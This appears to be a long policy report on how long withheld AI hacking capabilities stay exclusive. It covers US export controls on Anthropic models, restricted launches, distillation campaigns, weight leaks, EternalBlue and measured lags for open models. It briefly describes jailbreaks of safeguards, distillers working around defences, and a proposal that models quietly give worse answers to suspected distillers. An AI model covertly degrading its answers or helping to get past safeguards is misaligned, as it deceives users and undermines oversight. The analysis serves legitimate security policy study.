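Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. It aimed to make them hard to find or of little use to an attacker, and to watch for people using them. The company argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it.

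The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

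The government lifted the restriction in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 American organisations regained access to the model. The more dangerous version therefore returned first, while the public version remained unavailable.

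On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining export restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model still needed a licence. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them. Fable 5 was due back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Some later commentary correctly describes Mythos 5 as still restricted, but by then Anthropic was restricting it by its own choice.

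### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group that the government had approved. The request came from two offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, after OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

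OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so the launch combined a staged release with vetted access to the more dangerous version. OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not terms this strict, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

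*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives the date of the general launch as Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

OpenAI described its compliance with the government's request as voluntary. A White House official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July that the government had not given a "green light" because OpenAI did not need one. Legally this seems right, since nobody had sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. But the government making the request had taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been risky.

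### Thirty days for the government

Between these improvised restrictions, officials worked on a standing procedure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told several agencies to design one within 60 days. The agencies were to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose which trusted partners would get access next.

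The order's 30-day wait comes before release to partners, though many reports describe it as a wait before public release. The public gets access after the partners, and the order does not limit how long after.

The 30-day period was a compromise between the 90 days in an early draft and the 14 that companies wanted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had warned the president that the measure would slow the country down in its race with China. But Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, said the government should be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

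This executive order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that companies face no penalty for staying out. But they expect that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

The White House said on 3 August that the procedure was ready. It briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day, and the companies that attended agreed to the procedure, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An August *Scoop* in Axios reported that during the 30 days, only a limited number of employees may use the model, which has to stay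 in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who opens it. These precautions matter because each additional copy of the weights could be stolen.

Secrecy makes the arrangement difficult to judge. Outsiders do not know the threshold or who the trusted partners are, and they cannot easily tell which models have gone through the review. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that companies the White House left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

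Since then the administration has relied more on companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and a committee of its board should review its compliance by the end of January 2027. None of the deadlines requires anyone to delay a release or limit who gets a model.

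The government's testing centre is also weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says it has $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent published research. This matters less for the 30-day reviews, because the June order gives the decision to the National Security Agency.

### China's talks on export limits

China may be considering similar limits on its own companies, though the public evidence is thin. A column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard relays reports that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Officials reportedly also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups, and had told the developer Moonshot AI to get approval before taking foreign venture capital. Some months earlier, legal scholars had met to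 outline a law that would let the government keep frontier systems inside the country or withhold them from the public.

The column reports no decision. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so any rules in force by then did not prevent the release. The columnist still sees a reason to take the talks seriously, because China has used cheap models to extend its economic influence and would give up some of that influence by holding models back.

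### Publicity, computing power and politics

Some people doubt the official reasons for these restrictions. The Business Standard columnist called the Mythos affair "excellent marketing material" for Anthropic. A company that says its product is too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and customers may conclude that the products it does sell are also very good.

There is some evidence that older or cheaper tools could do the same work as Mythos Preview, in which case Anthropic was not withholding very much. In April the security commentator Zack Korman said he suspected that Opus 4.6, given the same $20,000 of computing, would also have found the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. In June Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed that its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

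But both objections are mainly about finding flaws, while Anthropic based its case for the restriction on exploits. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic experiment that separates the two. The researchers ran several models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause from one to five, where five meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached five on ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed. These are Anthropic's own numbers, though Epoch AI's index also put the model well ahead of the trend. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

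Publicity is a better explanation for Anthropic's announcement of the model than for its decision to restrict access. The announcement had made headlines by 8 April, and Anthropic could have started selling the model soon afterwards if publicity was all it wanted.

Some also suspect that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6. When Fable 5 came out in June, subscribers could use it under their normal plans for only two weeks. They then had to pay by use until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in those plans again, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The company was therefore short of computing power in June and probably in April too, which may have made waiting easier.

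A shortage of computing capacity cannot explain the restriction that remained, however. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone but kept Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. The two are the same model with different safeguards, sold at the same price, so a request to one presumably takes about as much computing as a request to the other.

The government's motives are also open to question. Anthropic had angered the administration by trying to limit how the Pentagon used its models, and the Business Standard columnist suggests that the June order may have been "a bit of strong-arming". The weak evidence that Anthropic describes would fit this explanation. OpenAI's treatment fits it less well, because OpenAI had no such quarrel and still had to accept a restricted launch two weeks later. Officials may simply have been alarmed and lacking better tools.

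### What a developer and a state can enforce

A developer can withhold only its own model. Anthropic could not make OpenAI vet customers carefully, and it had no say in when Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

A state can overrule a developer. Lutnick's letter cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide within hours, against the company's wishes. Those who lost access included American defenders whom the government did not want to stop, and a court might not uphold the legal powers on which the letter relied. The 30-day procedure is gentler and has a firmer legal basis, but a company can decline to take part.

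Both American methods work only on companies under American law. In June, while Fable 5 was offline, people could still download GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting each other off. The US government could forbid American companies to host or use a Chinese model, and by August it appeared to be considering rules for open models. But such rules would not remove a model from a criminal's computer in another country.

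China has more power over Zhipu than any other state. If it stopped Zhipu from publishing weights, that could extend the exclusive period against criminals by more than any American order could. But an export ban that still let Zhipu publish its weights inside China would probably achieve little, because one person with the file and a foreign internet connection could pass it on to everyone else.

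## How a copyable capability escapes its holder

In 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared this to the American military having Tomahawk missiles stolen, Fortune (2017) reported. In one respect the theft was worse, because an army would eventually notice a missing missile, while the NSA still had all its tools and they worked as well as before. Whoever took them could also easily make any number of copies.

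Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Model weights are non-rival, and stolen copies are as hard to recall as published ones. Theft is worse than publication in one way, because the developer may not know that anyone has the weights.

The owner of a set of weights or an exploit can lock the file away, but a rival can acquire the capability without it. The rival may train a model on the withheld model's answers, build an equally capable one independently, or hear that the capability is possible and decide to try. Securing the file does little to prevent the first and nothing to prevent the other two.

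### Theft and leaks of model weights

A popular model runs on thousands of machines, and many employees work on it, so there are many ways to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 kinds of attack that could expose the weights. They also defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the world's best state hackers on a top-priority mission. They thought companies were years away from the fifth level and would need the government's help to reach it.

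Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers, so that a file as large as the weights takes a long time to steal. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes its K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights). At half a byte per parameter, the file would be about 1.5 terabytes. If the servers could send out only 10 megabits a second, the speed of a slow home connection, copying out the whole file would take about two weeks, which would give the owner time to notice.

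The higher security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 had a limit of this kind. It was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not a state that singled the company out. It therefore supported a plan to keep weights from criminals better than a plan to keep them from China. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

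The best-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but by then anyone who wanted the model could find it.

### Distillation

A rival that cannot get the weights can still learn from the model's answers. It sends the stronger model many tasks, saves the replies, and trains its own weaker model on them. Training on each example adjusts the weaker model's weights slightly to make the stronger model's reply more probable. After enough examples, the weaker model gets better at similar tasks it has never seen. This works best when the replies include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger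 model can also invent practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to somebody else's model requires only access, which an ordinary customer has.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Together they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

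The figures average about 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so a single account may not look suspicious. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one narrow skill. Banning individual accounts achieves little because the resellers who supply them open new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

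Most of those customers have nothing to do with distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to American models that they cannot get legally, sometimes at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The resellers charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers as training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this trade is especially hard to stop. The conversations are genuine, so they show no unusual pattern to detect.

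Some laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, then allegedly produced genuine conversations themselves by passing their own customers' requests to Claude, and trained on its replies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days and presented Claude's answers to customers as its own model's. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, over nine times the total in the February report.

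Anthropic's September report on misuse describes how the company has made distillation harder (Anthropic, 2026). Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so a rival learns less from a stolen transcript. Customers who seem suspicious may have to prove who they are. The company also strengthened its automatic detection when it launched Fable 5, which seems to have had some effect. Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking ability, found its defences harder to get past and switched to the older Opus 4.6, according to Infobae.

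A developer can prevent nearly all distillation by not selling the model. While only about fifty organisations could use Mythos Preview, resellers had no accounts or conversations to sell. Uren argues that the June export order would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of Fable 5, but only because it stopped everyone from using the model. This is also why Elbaum wants the American military to have the strongest models before the public does.

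### The White House memorandum and the dispute over what distillation transfers

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. PBS (2026) reported that the administration promised to work with American companies to identify these campaigns. The other measures were mild. Officials would share information, help develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold the foreign companies to account. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed only to exploring. A bill that a House committee had advanced the day before would go further by creating a public list of offenders and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

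China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures. Scholars at Fudan University saw the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. American companies also train on Chinese models' outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

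How much distillation weakens withholding depends on how much of a model's ability it transfers. According to the memorandum, distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had recently stopped being reliably true. The evidence was ten tests in which a model had to break into a system by finding and exploiting a flaw. The flaws were not public, so no model could have memorised them. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, from which it had allegedly been distilled, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus regularly beat Opus 4.6 too. The previous Qwen model had done badly on these tests despite high scores on public benchmarks, which matches the memorandum's description of distilled models.

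A single clear case is enough to show that a distilled model can overtake the one it learned from, even though ten tests are not many and newer American models still beat GLM-5.1. This can happen because a developer can gain most of the original model's ability through distillation and then continue with its own training.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better evidence for the memorandum. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, said that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Yet in July the British and American government testing centres had found K3 far behind US models at hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models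 averaged 76.2.

There are two likely reasons. Fable 5 hands sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, so a distiller who asks them does not get Fable's answers. Moonshot also had little time. When it was promoting K3 in Shanghai on 17 July, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 19 days, with the export order in between. K3 suggests that a developer can sell a model to the public and still keep one dangerous skill out of the training data rivals collect from it, but it is weaker evidence of what a year of distillation would achieve.

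NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) takes a much stronger position on how far Chinese developers depend on distillation, calling it the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". However, the advisory's dates cannot all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek may well have distilled both for later models.

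The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This would probably work to some extent, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Independent development

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company catching up through its own work. By late June 2026, its GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on important hacking benchmarks, and none of the accusations of distillation concern OpenAI. It had researchers, plenty of chips and a strong programming model to start from.

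Hacking ability comes with general skill at programming. It also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, so the model can improve without a stronger model to imitate.

Zhipu's account of its own model fits this. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as Zhipu did more of the later training, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Both Anthropic and the American agencies accuse Zhipu of distillation, so it has a motive to credit its own training. But even if GLM-5.3 learned mainly from Opus 4.6, it did better than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's test of taking full control of a program. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 tasks and Opus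 4.6 in none. On another test, which used flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

The comparison is inconclusive because Zhipu allegedly distilled newer models as well, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Most plausibly, Zhipu used American models to improve general programming and reasoning, and its own training produced much of the skill at exploitation. If so, stopping distillation would have delayed GLM-5.3 but not prevented it.

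Moonshot later tried to prevent its models from learning to hack. For K3.1 Pro, announced in autumn 2026, it removed material on hacking from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. According to the Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model still scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without the precautions, and did better than its predecessor.

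Only governments can do much to slow independent development. They can limit a rival's access to chips or restrict what their own developers publish, though neither measure requires the rival to give up the research. Shortly before Moonshot's announcement, China took a step towards restricting publication with draft export controls on AI systems that write malicious software and on some that find flaws.

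### Learning that something is possible

Research is risky because a team may spend a year on something that turns out to be impossible. When another company announces that it has succeeded, the team's managers can stop worrying that the goal is impossible and assign more people and computing power to it. The announcement may also indicate which approach worked.

In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, partly so that competitors could not train on it, but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the results kept improving with more training and longer reasoning. In November DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. The American agencies say that DeepSeek was distilling American models around then, so it probably did not rely on OpenAI's announcement alone.

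AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that in March 2026 an error in Anthropic's web content management system exposed internal documents describing its Mythos model as a step change in performance. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed. The error exposed no weights, and it probably made little difference to rivals, since Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

Competitors learned more from that planned announcement, in which Anthropic attributed the hacking skill to general progress. A competitor could conclude that it needed no new method and should keep improving its programming model.

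### EternalBlue

The hacking tools that Smith compared to missiles included EternalBlue, the closest precedent for a withheld AI capability. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing to let an attacker take over a machine across a network. The NSA used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. One former employee said in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* that gathering intelligence with it was "like fishing with dynamite".

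The NSA knew the tool was dangerous. In the early years, its hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, partly because the tool tended to crash the computers it attacked. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw it exploited, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools. How the group got them is unclear. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had allegedly taken almost all of the agency's hacking tools, but this does not establish that the Shadow Brokers got theirs from him. The government now thought the tools had lost much of their value for spying, and the NSA warned Microsoft, which published a fix in March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

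Four weeks later, on 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine, and disrupted British hospitals, Russia's interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to the White House.

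Both attacks came after Microsoft had published the fix, so EternalBlue worked only on machines that had not installed it. The damage could have been far worse if the leak had come before the NSA's warning. The Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit that even a novice could use, whereas a description of the flaw would have been useful only to someone with the time and skill to build a tool from it.

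People disagree about whether the NSA should have kept the flaw secret. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, said that revealing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said that the NSA already reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it found. Schneier objected in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the agency had left important American systems exposed to the flaw for years. The 90 per cent figure is not very reassuring, because the flaws the agency keeps are presumably the most powerful ones.

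A Chinese group known as Buckeye may have obtained the NSA's methods before the Shadow Brokers did. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before any of them became public. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. Using a secret tool against someone gives them a chance to study it, much as selling access to a model gives customers a chance to distil it. The NSA could keep that risk low by choosing each target, but Anthropic could not do the same with Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people could use.

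Microsoft could make EternalBlue useless on any computer that installed one update, but no update can do that to a leaked AI model, because the model can look for another flaw when somebody fixes the last one.

### How often others find the same flaw

Even if nobody had stolen EternalBlue, somebody else might have found the flaw it exploited. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent in *Taking Stock*, published the same year.

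If the yearly rate stays constant, a flaw has about a 75 per cent chance of remaining exclusive for five years on RAND's estimate, but only a 33 to 44 per cent chance on Herr and colleagues' estimate. A spy agency could therefore cite RAND to justify keeping flaws secret, and its critics could cite Herr and colleagues in reply.

Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Ablon and Bogart had a private collection of more than 200 exploits that skilled hackers had built and kept secret. The flaws behind them were probably harder to find than most. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues used more than 4,000 flaws that people had reported to the makers of popular software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. Many people search these programs at once, often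 with the same automatic tools and in the hope of a reward, so they find the same flaws. For a secret stockpile, Ablon and Bogart's figure is probably too low because it misses silent rediscoveries, and Herr and colleagues' figure may be too high because it includes so many easy flaws.

Both estimates describe people searching before AI models could do the work. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had survived decades of expert review, which suggests that people very rarely discovered such flaws. Once thousands of people can run equally capable models on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws at around the same time. A flaw would then stay secret for much less time than either estimate implies, which would affect spy agencies and criminals as much as it helped defenders.

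### Each partner is another way in

A model that nobody outside the company can use is relatively safe from leaks, but it does not help the hospitals and software makers that need it. Adding partners gets more software repaired, though each one also exposes the model to employees, contractors and computers that the developer does not control.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider gain access during the exclusive period. With 12 partners, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent. With 50 it is about 40 per cent, and with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion in June, it is 87 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but similar figures give the same pattern. The benefit of each new partner probably falls as the list grows, because a sensible developer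 starts with the makers of the most widely used software. Later partners may also have weaker security than Apple or Google.

Outsiders apparently gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it was announced. Members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, told Bloomberg that they had been using the model since that day, Tech Brew (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company. Two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

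The group reportedly used the model where it was running, and there is no sign that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Giving partners access through an API therefore makes a leak less serious, but not less likely. By contrast, the French developer Mistral had given some early customers the weights of one of its models, and in January 2024 an employee of one of those customers put a copy online. By the time Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, which he blamed on an "over-enthusiastic" employee, other people had downloaded the model.

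## How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

A rival needs only one way of getting a withheld capability. It can steal the weights, distil the model, build an equal one, or wait for somebody else to publish one. The exclusive period against that rival therefore ends on the earliest date on which any of these routes gives it an equal capability. If the holder reached the capability on date t₀, and the rival's routes would succeed on dates t₁, t₂ and so on, then

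exclusive period = min(t₁, t₂, …) − t₀

A rival gets a withheld capability by whichever route is fastest, so an average over the routes would be misleading. Suppose a criminal gang could train an equal model in ten years, steal the weights in two, or download a model that another developer will publish in five months. The average is more than four years, but the gang will have the capability in five months, even if the holder makes its weights impossible to steal.

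Holders do not know these dates in advance, and this uncertainty shortens the period of exclusivity they can expect. Suppose a rival has three independent routes to the capability, each with the same constant chance of succeeding each month and each taking 12 months on average. The first success then comes after four months on average, because the rival can use whichever route works first. Closing one route raises the average to six months, and closing a second raises it to 12. The holder gains most from closing the last routes, but one of those is usually independent development, which it cannot stop.

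The length of the exclusive period also depends on the rival. Anthropic had no exclusive period against the private group that got into Mythos Preview through a vendor, since the group reportedly had access on the day of the announcement. A person with only a gaming computer has to wait longer than others who rely on published weights, until an equal model is small enough to run on it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that wait was a year or less for frontier models in general as of August 2025.

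### From test scores to months

Researchers usually use the capability lag to estimate how long a withheld capability stays exclusive. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by counting back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or better score. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about as well, 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days.

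By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, and Kimi's score was 93 days old, so someone who relied on open models was 93 days behind that day. The ability itself had taken 64 days to become downloadable.

A lag also differs from an exclusive period in its starting point. To measure a lag, a researcher starts with the follower's model and identifies the older model it has caught up with. An exclusive period starts from one particular model and lasts until someone matches it. The two are similar when progress is steady but can differ a lot after a sudden jump. In July, the British institute AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, but the models it had caught up with came before Mythos Preview. AISI warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent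 jumps.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, was 95 days behind on the general index that Raschka used, but the British and American testing centres found it far behind on hacking. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, while its general figure for 2026 was four months.

Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for models of all ages, because each benchmark belongs to the period when it was designed. Once the best models get nearly everything right, weaker models can match their scores without being as capable. Axios reported that Zhipu's figure of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, was higher than Fable 5's score. But Epoch AI had suspected in June that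 the best models were already close to the highest score possible on the test.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can matter as much as which model it is. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. Lyptus also found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the gain from the higher limit equals about ten months of progress, which is more than most measured lags between open and closed models. An attacker can therefore sometimes make up for having an older model by using more tokens, though some models get stuck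 however many they use.

Raschka's method counts only models that the public could use, and Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is a serious gap for studying withholding, because the method would ignore Mythos Preview and start counting from Fable 5 on 9 June. Followers have unreleased models too. Zhipu's staff, for example, were obviously using GLM-5.3 before the company announced it.

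Someone who downloads a model also needs computers to run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the weights would be about 160 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary home computer but manageable on rented servers. The day a developer publishes the weights is therefore the earliest a criminal could use them, and using them against thousands of targets at once would take more money.

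### The measured lags

AISI's July study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, and eight needed at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both released four months before it, and the result was similar at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

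The second test was an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps that the model had to complete in order, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

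AISI's range of four to seven months combines these two results. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. Those networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI also did not tune its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Even so, the gap was narrower than in 2025, when it was six to ten months.

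The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines many tests into a single score by estimating each model's ability from how many tasks it solves and how hard they are. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 91% of the time on a task the other solves half the time. On a suite covering several subjects, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

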